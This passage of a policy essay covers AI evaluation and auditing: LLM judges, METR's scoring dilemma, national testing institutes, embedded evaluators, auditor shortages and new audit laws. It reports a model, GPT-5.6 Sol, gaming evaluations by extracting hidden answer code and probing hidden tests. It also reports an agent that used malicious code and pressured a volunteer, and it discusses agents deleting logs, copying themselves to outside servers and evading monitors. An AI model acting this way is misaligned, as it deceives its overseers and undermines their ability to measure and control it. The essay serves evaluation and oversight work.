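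A statistical test on the models' marks found strong evidence that essay quality differed between topics (p = 0.00019), but the human raters' marks for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had marked essays about being busy slightly too high and those about distance learning slightly too low. Kappa, which measures agreement between raters, doesn't show whether errors cancel out or favour one group, and errors that favour one group can make groups appear to differ when they don't.

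Arawjo recommends that people mark at least 30 randomly chosen answers for each group or model in the comparison. Engineers must not have used those answers to adjust the judge. He corrects the scores with *prediction-powered inference*, which estimates the average difference between human and automated marks and includes the uncertainty of that estimate in the result. Lee and colleagues warn that this method can be biased if the share of correct answers differs between the calibration set and the test set. A fresh random sample avoids this problem, but their formula is safer with an older set, as long as the judge's error rates haven't changed.

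### When the graders have to choose a rule

These corrections depend on agreement about what counts as success. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks at 50% reliability. It found that what counted as success was unclear, because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software.

In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It also used intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting the cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Leaving out those attempts removed all of METR's data on several informative long tasks and gave 71 hours,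 with an interval from 13 to 11,400.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

Each rule for scoring cases where the model cheated depends on an assumption about what it could have done without cheating. Counting these cases as failures assumes the model would have failed, although it may have cheated on a task it could do. Counting them as successes treats finding the answer as equal to days of programming. Leaving them out makes sense only if the model is no more likely to cheat on tasks it finds difficult, which seems doubtful.

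The right rule also depends on the claim the result is meant to support. A company that wants the model to write software should count cheating as failure, because it would be paying for work the model hadn't done. But someone assessing whether the model could escape from a test environment should treat the same behaviour as evidence of skill, and would find a separate account of what the model exploited much more useful than a time horizon.

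METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not significantly more capable than the best existing models at software and research work. This expert judgement is reasonable, but it rests partly on scores that OpenAI supplied.

Evaluators can at least choose the rule before they see the results. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a protocol for registering evaluation plans in advance. Registration wouldn't have solved METR's problem, since METR already had a standard rule and still didn't trust the result. Repairing the tasks would help more. Clearer instructions might too, because METR thinks the wording of a task can affect how often models cheat.

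### Whether experts are reliable enough

When an evaluation relies heavily on experts, their mistakes could undermine it. Goldfarb and colleagues cite decades of psychological research in which simple rules often predicted outcomes better than experts using unstructured judgement. Experts do best in fields with regular patterns and prompt feedback. A security specialist quickly learns whether an attack worked, but someone who predicts how terrorists will use AI may never learn whether the prediction was right.

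Evaluators can reduce some of these errors by hiding which model wrote each answer, so that a grader who admires one company can't favour it. Using several graders also helps if they make different mistakes. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. But if all three learned the same mistaken idea in graduate school, neither a majority vote nor blinding will correct it, and the graders will still agree closely.

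Goldfarb and colleagues accept that expert consensus isn't the same as truth, and that a different panel might reach different conclusions. Evaluators could test this by having a second panel label the same answers. That would be expensive, but it is hard to see another way to find out how much a result depends on who was on the panel.

When possible, checking outcomes is better than relying on a specialist's judgement. A specialist doesn't need to judge whether code looks right if a program can run it, or whether advice on growing cells sounds sensible if somebody can follow it and count the living cells. But outcomes can be slow or dangerous to check, or hard to define. Nobody can run an experiment to establish whether a news summary is neutral, for example. Outcome checks can also reward the wrong thing, as they did when GPT-5.6 Sol got hold of hidden answers and somebody still had to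 look at how it had succeeded.

So the objection is a good reason to distrust one expert's unexplained mark, but not to replace experts with an automated judge. The judge learns from expert labels or from an engineer's idea of quality, so it can repeat a person's mistakes thousands of times.

### Whether experts are still needed

Models now outscore virologists on virology questions, and an automated judge may also mark answers more accurately than an expert. Measuring such a judge by its agreement with the expert can understate its accuracy. Suppose an expert marks 90% of answers correctly and an automated judge marks 98% correctly, with independent errors. They will agree on only about 88% of answers. An evaluator who treats the expert as infallible will conclude that the judge is wrong about 12% of the time, when the true figure is 2%.

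That is a serious problem for calibration, and it will get worse as models improve. Part of the answer is for experts to concentrate on the cases where they disagree with the judge, read its reasons and look for evidence that would settle the matter. People can often check an argument that they couldn't have come up with, as mathematicians do when a model solves an open problem. Epoch's review of FrontierMath divided the work between AI and people in a similar way.

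A high score on exam questions also doesn't make a model a good judge of every test. The score doesn't show whether the tasks represent the threat, whether a beginner could follow the advice, or how to count cheating. A model may also miss errors it would make itself, so using it to mark a similar model can hide the mistakes evaluators need to find.

Experts can't fully check work that is better than their own. If a model proposes an experiment that no biologist would have thought of, and the biologists can't fault the reasoning, their approval is only weak evidence that it will work. To find out, somebody would have to run the experiment, which nobody should do in the most dangerous areas of biology.

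## How evaluation organisations arrange their specialists

An organisation that needs a virologist can employ one, borrow one from another public body, or pay an outside group to do the work. The choice affects how much time she gets with a model, which secrets she can see, whether she can publish a result that the developer dislikes, and who combines her findings with everyone else's. The British, French and American governments have chosen differently, and AI developers have their own arrangements.

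### Permanent teams at the UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI employs many of its specialists directly. *Our Research Agenda* divides the institute's work on particular risks into six domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science (which covers chemical and biological risks), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, the manipulation of people, and the effects of widespread AI use on society and the economy.

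Two other groups support all the domains. One develops better ways to measure what models can do, and the other tries to get the best possible performance out of them. A virologist at AISI can therefore ask a colleague how many questions her test needs, or whether a model failed only because it lacked the right tools.

AISI's cyber work uses both its own specialists and those of partner organisations. AISI and partners such as the NCSC identify attacks that could do serious harm. AISI then works out which abilities a model would need to make those attacks easier, and builds automated tests for them. It had more than 80 such tests when it wrote the agenda. Mixed teams of cybersecurity and AI specialists also probe models by hand to find abilities that the automated tests miss.

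AISI consults the Home Office and law enforcement on criminal misuse. The autonomous systems researchers have borrowed methods from nuclear power and aviation, including *fault tree analysis*, which starts with an accident and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. If the accident is an agent copying itself to an outside server, the tree might show that a network block has to fail and a monitor has to miss the transfer. The researchers can then test whether a model could cause each failure.

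UK AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a job advertisement for its Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team, seeks cybersecurity experts and software engineers at all levels of seniority. Recruits might build a cyber range, test an unreleased model, or investigate odd behaviour such as cheating. The agenda lists cyber misuse and autonomous systems separately, but this team covers both. Combining them makes sense because an agent trying to escape human control would probably need to hack something.

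Any division into domains leaves gaps. In AISI's July incident, an agent used malicious code and pressured a volunteer. Cybersecurity specialists would expect the code, but the pressure belongs to the domain that studies manipulation. The cyber test that went wrong also had looser network controls than AISI's other evaluations. Someone has to compare the teams' practices and ask why one team's differ.

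Outsiders can't check some of AISI's work. AISI deliberately leaves details about dual-use science out of the agenda, and the advertised job requires security clearance. This secrecy protects dangerous information, but it also prevents independent biologists from judging whether the tests are good.

AISI also depends on developers' cooperation. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of that year, and that its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. AISI has a research partnership with Google DeepMind too. These close relationships give it better access, but could make it more reluctant to criticise a company publicly. AISI has no regulatory powers, so after it reports its findings, the developer decides what to do unless ministers step in.

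### Four public bodies in France

France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) brings together organisations that already had their own specialists. LNE (2025) describes its inauguration on 31 January 2025 and lists four members:

- ANSSI, the national agency for information security.
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science.
- PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation.
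- LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory.

INESIA's missions are to evaluate AI models' performance and reliability, to make advanced models secure, and to support regulation.

If a French ministry wanted a chatbot to answer questions about tax, France could evaluate it without recruiting a new team. ANSSI could try to make it reveal taxpayers' records, LNE could measure how often its answers are wrong, Inria could investigate why it makes those mistakes, and PEReN could advise on the rules it has to follow.

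But suppose that LNE finds 97% of the answers correct and ANSSI finds a security weakness that a determined attacker could exploit. Someone has to decide whether the ministry should use the chatbot. INESIA's two leaders might well disagree, because the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security is responsible for security and the Directorate General for Enterprise represents the government's interest in business. According to LNE, the four members share the technical coordination, but LNE doesn't say in either of its accounts who would settle a dispute.

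A federation could also be slow. If a developer offers a model for one week before release, four organisations have to agree quickly on who will test what and who may see the results, so that there is time left for testing. LNE wrote its accounts as a member of INESIA, which was still new, so they are better evidence of how the institute is designed than of how well it works.

### Different tests in one laboratory

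LNE also tests AI products for clients. It counts more than 1,500 evaluations over more than 15 years, on products that include medical devices, voice assistants and air traffic management systems. This total is not directly comparable with AISI's 30 models, because checking how accurately a program transcribes speech can be a much smaller job than testing a frontier model for several dangerous abilities.

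A robot shows the advantage of having many kinds of equipment in one place. LNE has three test platforms, each of which can reveal faults that another would miss:

1. In a pure simulation, LNE tests the robot's algorithm in up to several million variations of an environment. This is fast and repeatable, but it doesn't show whether the robot's own computer is quick enough.
2. LNE can put the real robot in front of a 300-degree screen. Cameras track its movements, and a digital copy makes the same movements in the simulated world. The test now includes the robot's processing speed and battery.
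3. LNE can test the robot on real obstacles, such as rough ground and door handles, and at different temperatures.

LNE also offers security audits, so it could test both a hospital robot's movements and its defences against hackers. For other products, LNE has software that compares a system's output with reference answers, but a specialist still has to supply those answers.

LNE helps developers choose measures and plan evaluations, tests their products, and certifies the processes they use to develop AI. This range of services also makes it harder for LNE to be the independent third party it says it is, because someone who helped a developer write an evaluation plan is poorly placed to notice that the plan omits an important danger. To avoid this, LNE would need to stop staff who advise a client from also assessing it.

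A laboratory also tests only what its client asks it to test. For Median's lung cancer software, that was two of the four functions. The client may end up with several accurate test reports but no outside opinion on whether the whole product is safe.

### A small American centre that borrows specialists

The US centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as the government's main point of contact for companies that want to test their systems. The centre focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and works with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies.

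In 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. Specialists from across government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. An intelligence analyst can therefore contribute without changing jobs or taking classified information out of a secure building.

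The centre also gets help from companies. Its partnership with Scale AI produced the chemistry benchmark DualChem. According to FedScoop, Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the government contributed its knowledge of the risks and Scale had the capacity to build a good test. He thinks the government should also analyse the results and make the policy decisions. That division is sensible as long as the centre has chemists who can recognise a flaw in Scale's test.

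Even with borrowed expertise, the project took about 20 months, from the announcement of the partners' agreement in February 2025 to the release of DualChem in October 2026. Fenkell hopes to repeat the process in other fields, which should be faster now that the partners have done it once. According to NIST, the centre also has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit.

Another part of NIST, its Technology Test and Evaluation Division, uses data from specialists in its AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE), launched in July (NIST, 2026). A geneticist, for example, could submit an unpublished dataset with a task for models to perform on it. NIST would run leading models on the task and tell her how well each one did. Developers would learn their models' scores but never see the data, so they couldn't train on it.

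The programme started with three tests and results from one model, but NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* lists the first subjects as quantum science, genomics and public safety video, and reports NIST's warning that scores on so few tasks may not predict performance elsewhere. NIST will choose early datasets partly by how easy they are to add, so the first results may cover convenient subjects better than important ones. Because AITE's data is hidden, outside specialists can't check it for errors as FutureHouse did with Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions it could read.

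Having many partners doesn't guarantee that they contribute much. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that about 280 organisations had joined NIST's AI consortium. One of its six new working groups covers chemical and biological security. But NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings or achievements, so it is hard to tell whether the members had done anything useful.

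### Why borrowing has not been enough

A centre that relies on outsiders still needs enough staff to direct them and check their work. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI's 2026 budget is $10 million, the same as in each of the previous two years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a figure of about $15 million, including money from a loan, and reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

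Its leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reports that Chris Fall left, after which NIST's director took over temporarily. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre still had no permanent leader.

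Good tests don't help much if decision-makers ignore them. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the US government imposed export controls on them. Transformer concluded that the centre's findings had little influence, and that the decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. It also noted that the published safety documents for those models and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American centre. This comparison may be slightly unfair, because the centre may have reported its most important findings privately.

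According to Transformer, in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, so the public can no longer easily check its work. NIST's website does list an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the ban either began after that assessment appeared or had exceptions. ABC News also reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

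The centre's independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its official duties may conflict too. NIST has it evaluate American models for security risks, but also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. A foreign regulator might use a finding that an American model was dangerous to justify such regulation.

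### Outside specialists that a developer chooses

Developers do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced all 519 evaluations cited in 75 *system cards* and found that 68% were internal. System cards are the documents that developers publish about their models' abilities and safety. The same outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and developers partly funded some of them.

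The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, gives several reasons for using outside evaluators, including confirming a developer's claims and adding expertise the developer lacks. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside tests as additional evidence. In both accounts, outsiders support an overall assessment that the developer still runs.

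Several organisations divided the work of testing OpenAI's recent models. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5's knowledge of biology, and AISI tested its cyber abilities. For GPT-5.6, AISI looked for weaknesses in the safeguards, and METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon. OpenAI decided whether to release the models.

An outside specialist may have only a few days to learn how a model works. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that evaluators often have limited access, information and time, which can make their tests less rigorous. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship between evaluators and developers, with no uniform rules for evaluators to rely on. An evaluator who complains too loudly about poor access might be denied access next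 time.

### Evaluators inside the company

An *embedded evaluator* works for an outside organisation but has employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. This arrangement is most useful for finding dangers that come from how the developer uses its own AI. For example, a monitor might correctly flag an agent's attempt to delete its logs but send the alert to an inbox that nobody reads. An evaluator who tested only the monitor would conclude that it works, while an embedded evaluator could discover the problem by asking staff who reads the alerts.

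*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR carried out the first such assessment at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about.

Working on site doesn't guarantee that evaluators have enough access or enough people. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, investigated the attack on Hugging Face, spending six days on site at OpenAI. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much to analyse that they delegated a lot of it to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

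Charnock and colleagues, writing in September, recommend a more permanent arrangement that would cover at least three subjects:

- Monitoring. Evaluators would check whether monitors cover everything important that internal agents do, and whether people respond to the alerts.
- Security controls and permissions. Evaluators would find out what agents are allowed to do and whether they can get round the restrictions.
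- Alignment. Evaluators would look for behaviour such as deception, from a model's training onwards.

Evaluators would have the same access as the developer's employees who do similar work, and the developer would have to explain any refusal of access. They would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information but not embarrassing conclusions, and the evaluators would say whether any removal affected their findings.

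Under the proposal, a named senior employee would also be accountable for the company's response to the findings, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body. The company would publish its plan for dealing with the recommendations. As the system matures, evaluators would take the worst unresolved cases to a government body.

Developers have reasons to hesitate before bringing in evaluators, who might see commercial secrets by accident, find something legally awkward, or take up the time of busy staff. Charnock and colleagues suggest security vetting, supervised access and a period during which former evaluators can't join a competitor. These measures would help, but evaluators who work alongside a company's engineers for a year may still start to share their assumptions. Rotating evaluators regularly would reduce this risk, although each new one would need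 time to learn the systems.

After the first two assessments, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Six companies, including those two, then signed a White House document that NPR says includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Such a pledge is much weaker than Charnock and colleagues' proposal unless it specifies what the evaluator can see and publish.

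### How the arrangements compare

No organisation has tested the same model under each arrangement, so the following comparison is a matter of judgement:

| Arrangement | Depth | Speed | Secrecy | Independence | Who makes the overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's permanent teams | High in its chosen fields | Fast once it has a model | Cleared staff, some unpublished work | Separate from developers, but needs their cooperation | Developer, unless ministers act |
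| INESIA's four members | Potentially high in each member's field | Probably slow when members must agree | Depends on sharing between members | Public bodies with different aims | Unclear |
| LNE's laboratory | High for measurable performance | Depends on the product and equipment | Client may control what becomes public | Clients pay, and may also get advice | Client or regulator |
| CAISSI and its partners | Depends on whom it can borrow | Varies widely | Can use classified information | Exposed to political pressure | Unclear within government |
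| Outsiders at a developer | Narrow for short tests, high for embedded teams | Fast if contracts are ready | Developer controls much of the information | At risk from dependence on the developer | Developer |

AISI's model seems best for dangers that take years of specialist knowledge and some secret information to assess. It is expensive, and a country with few AI specialists might do better to connect the bodies it already has, as France did. Embedded evaluators can see things that evaluators in the other arrangements cannot, but they are a poor replacement for a laboratory trial or a set of virology questions. A sensible developer would use several of these arrangements at once.

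The more evaluators there are, the greater the risk that no one looks at their results together. Suppose a biologist finds that a model gives excellent advice about dangerous experiments, but rates the risk as low because a filter blocks the answers. A security specialist gets past the filter, but rates that as a minor problem because he thinks the model knows little biology. Both findings are correct, but each specialist has relied on a protection that the other has shown to be missing. Someone who read both reports would quickly notice this.

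A developer is usually the only party with every report, so it can make the overall judgement most easily, but it also has the most to lose from delaying a release. It would be better if a named outsider read all the results, asked for further tests and published a single opinion, including any disagreement among the specialists. A government institute could do this if developers gave it the other evaluators' reports. The opinion would be useful even if the outsider couldn't block a release, because a company that ignored it would have to do so publicly.

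### Whether developers act on the findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Harvard study from November 2026, examined what happened after outsiders reported problems with frontier models. It collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Many findings did not concern a danger in an identifiable company's model, so the researchers narrowed the set to 211 that might indicate a credible hazard under developers' own safety policies. Of these, 179 met their criteria for a significant risk.

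The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179, or 86%. They also found that 40 of the 211 findings had influenced government policy, and only one had led to binding action.

The 86% can include findings that companies acted on privately, because the study counted a response only if the company published a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly connected it to the finding. If AISI told a developer about a way round its filters and the developer quietly fixed it, the study would record no response. AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic probably led to some fixes of this kind, since Beaumont says that AISI helped to fix critical vulnerabilities.

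Even so, the result is worrying, because outsiders can't tell a quiet fix from no fix. An evaluator who doesn't know what the company changed can't check whether the change worked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes the related complaint that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts and food supplies, which leaves the public without a reliable way to judge developers' safety claims.

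The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in industries such as food, medicines, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for access, for responding to findings, and for verifying that a company has fixed the problem. Stephen Casper worked on both this study and the proposal for embedded assessments, so the agreement between them on this point is not independent confirmation. But the published follow-up plans in that proposal would provide the record that the Belfer researchers could rarely find, and evaluators inside the company could test whether each fix had worked.

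## Finding, qualifying and paying evaluators

Employers say too few people have the skills to test AI, and new laws will increase the demand for them. Evaluators who are both competent and independent are especially hard to find, because the people who know frontier models best have often worked for the companies that build them.

### How scarce qualified people are

Most of the evidence comes from employers. METR had 35 staff in August 2026, when it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money to grow but couldn't find the people. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, reports that METR was offering salaries of up to $503,000.

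These figures fit her account. At the top salary, $71 million would pay 141 people for a year, about four times METR's staff. METR also has other expenses, such as computing power, and the money may have to last several years, but a lack of funds doesn't seem to be what keeps the team small.

Unfilled jobs are still weak evidence of how many people could do them. METR may set a very high standard, and some good candidates may prefer a job at a developer that also offers shares. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* says that the people METR struggled to hire were researchers. We can infer little from this about the supply of virologists or statisticians, who belong to much larger professions but may never have tested a language model.

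*Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a wider shortage. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of the relevant skills, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions that audits raise. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that designs standards for audits, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask", though not an insurmountable one. These are informed opinions rather than counts of people or vacancies.

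If a law required a team of six to work all year at each of five developers, it would take 30 people, nearly as many as METR employs. Six is a realistic team size, since the evaluator Apollo Research is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The industry can surely afford to hire 30 people, but it would be harder to find 30 who understand frontier models, own no shares in a developer and can start soon.

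Better evidence would include how long vacancies stay open, how many applicants pass a practical test, and how many audits evaluators turn down. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal from January 2026, recommends public reports on the supply and quality of auditors at least quarterly. Nobody appears to publish such figures yet.

The evidence for medical devices is no stronger. TEAM-NB, an association of European notified bodies, has said that few cybersecurity experts are available to help assess devices. Medtech Insight's *How Harmonized Standards Are The Answer To EU Notified Body Cybersecurity Work* reports that TEAM-NB wants a common approach to technical standards, security risk assessments and penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. The existing experts could probably assess more devices if every manufacturer presented its evidence in the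 same way, though this wouldn't increase the number of experts.

### What an audit team needs to know

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that outsiders use non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. The team would need deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, plus specialists in subjects such as biological weapons. Few organisations have all of these people, so a lead auditor would hire subcontractors, which might include law firms, accountants and penetration testers. The lead auditor would be responsible for the whole audit.

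The lead auditor's main job is to prevent what the proposal calls *abstraction errors*, in which a correct finding about one part of a company leads to a wrong conclusion about the whole. Suppose a biologist finds that the public version of a model refuses dangerous requests, but the developer has also supplied one customer with a version that has weaker filters. Further testing of the public version would not reveal the other one, so somebody has to get a list of every version and find out who uses each.

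Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team should mirror the development team role for role, because otherwise nobody can audit the roles the audit team lacks. He also thinks auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents may be no more useful than none.

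Mirroring the developer's team makes sense for the engineering work, but it also copies the team's gaps. If the developer had never employed a virologist, the audit team wouldn't have one either, even though the model might help someone grow a virus. The lead auditor should therefore also choose specialists according to the threat models. Guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, call for a broader range of expertise, including privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, biased outputs and physical safety, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The guidelines also recommend examining incentives inside the company.

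### Four levels of assurance

The number of people an audit needs depends partly on how certain its conclusions have to be. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Length and access | What auditors could find | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly testing models from outside | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and actual practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
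| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to systems, internal documents and staff | Careless practice and cherry-picked results | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models and records | Most concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

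Suppose a developer says its models won't help anyone make a biological weapon. At AAL-1, biologists would test the versions the developer supplied. At AAL-2, engineers would also check that those versions matched the ones customers use, and an interviewer would ask staff whether they had followed the release rules. At AAL-3, auditors could examine every internal model and watch for changes over several years. At AAL-4, they would allow that the developer might be lying and inspect its hardware and computing records for signs of a hidden model.

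The biologists' work might change fairly little between levels. Most of the extra work would fall to people who can interview staff, trace decisions or verify what a data centre has been doing.

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at present and AAL-4 as infeasible. It calls its cost estimates very uncertain, but if they are roughly right, one AAL-2 audit at each of five developers would cost at least $5 million, much less than METR raised in six months.

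Auditors would be harder to find than money, partly because the independence rules become stricter at each level. AAL-1 auditors would mainly have to disclose conflicts of interest. AAL-2 would add *cooling-off periods*, which require people to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor, and AAL-3 auditors couldn't take payment from the developer. These rules would exclude more candidates from the higher-level audits, which also need more people.

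### What the law requires of evaluators

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on auditors in September 2026. According to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a summary by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Newsom also asked a group of experts to report in November on whether developers should have to host embedded evaluators and whether the state should define an adequate audit.

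Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028. Irwin calls this a fairly light requirement because auditors will measure companies against their own promises. If a company has promised to test its models for biological risk, an accountant could confirm that the tests took place without knowing whether the questions were any good.

The proposed Mass Wins Act in Massachusetts would require annual compliance audits and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks about every four months. Evaluators would get advance access to models and the power to question companies. The evaluations would be difficult to do well without specialists in the relevant threats. Virginia is at an earlier stage and has told a commission to recommend how the state should license auditors.

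Article 70 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires national authorities to have enough permanently available staff with an in-depth understanding of the subjects it lists. Article 31 requires notified bodies to have staff with relevant knowledge and experience, and enough in-house expertise to judge work they contract out. Article 68 creates a scientific panel to advise on general-purpose models and requires its members to be independent of AI developers.

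The table compares what these rules say about competence. The American rows follow the descriptions by Transparency Coalition and Irwin.

| Law or proposal | Subjects it names | How it checks competence |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Left to working groups | Left to working groups |
| California AB 1405 | None described | Registration, with no test described |
| Illinois SB 315 | None described | None described |
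| Massachusetts proposal | None described | None described |
| EU national authorities | AI, data, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, standards and law | No test of individuals |
| EU notified bodies | The relevant AI systems, data and the Act's requirements | An authority assesses the organisation before designating it |
| EU scientific panel | AI | The European Commission selects experts who can demonstrate their expertise |

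Even the European list doesn't mention biology or chemistry, although "health and safety risks" could partly cover them. The Commission can choose panel members who understand both AI and virology, but the Act doesn't require it to.

Lawmakers could require auditors to show, for each threat they assess, that someone on the team has relevant training or experience. This rule would last longer than a long list of required disciplines, which would soon be out of date because models keep gaining abilities. It would also help if auditors named in their report the threats for which they had nobody suitable.

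A legal duty can also encourage companies to do the minimum. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that this can make it harder for assessors to get the support they need for deeper changes. But without a legal duty, a developer can avoid an audit.

### Experts who depend on the companies they assess

Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR. Miles Brundage, the founder of AVERI, led policy research at OpenAI. This experience is useful because former employees know which records exist and which questions staff would prefer to avoid. But they may also have friends at the company or own shares in it.

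*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a compromise. Lead auditors should own no shares directly in a company they audit, and everyone else on the team should disclose theirs. People who have recently left a developer could do narrow technical jobs under someone else's direction. For example, a former engineer could explain how the company stores its monitoring logs without deciding whether the company passes the audit. The paper acknowledges that a lead auditor could become a front for subcontractors who do all the real work. It suggests making lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

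Evaluation groups disagree about which donations are safe to accept. METR's fundraising page, *METR*, rules out donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. AVERI has accepted money from employees of leading AI companies and from the AI Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage says the employees want more accountability. That is plausible, and AVERI's conflict is less direct than an auditor's, but METR's rule is easier for outsiders to trust.

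Auditors' dependence on a few clients for their fees is a harder problem. Financial regulators often worry when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An AI auditor that worked only for five developers, all paying the same amount, would get 20% of its fees from each. It would need at least seven such clients to get below 15%, and there may not be seven frontier developers that want an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests setting a higher limit or having auditors do more work for other kinds of client.

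An evaluator that takes no fees still needs the AI company's permission to get access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the auditor laws, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." When OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could often approve individual members of the assessors' teams and choose which staff they spoke to.

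Apollo's agreement with OpenAI sets detailed limits on what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. These terms are much better than a veto, but they could still keep an employee's warning out of the report if OpenAI didn't confirm it and Apollo had no other evidence for it.

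Employees may also be reluctant to talk to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reposted CNBC story, reports that two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with these evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Even if OpenAI is right, the dismissals may make other staff more cautious.

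### Who should pay

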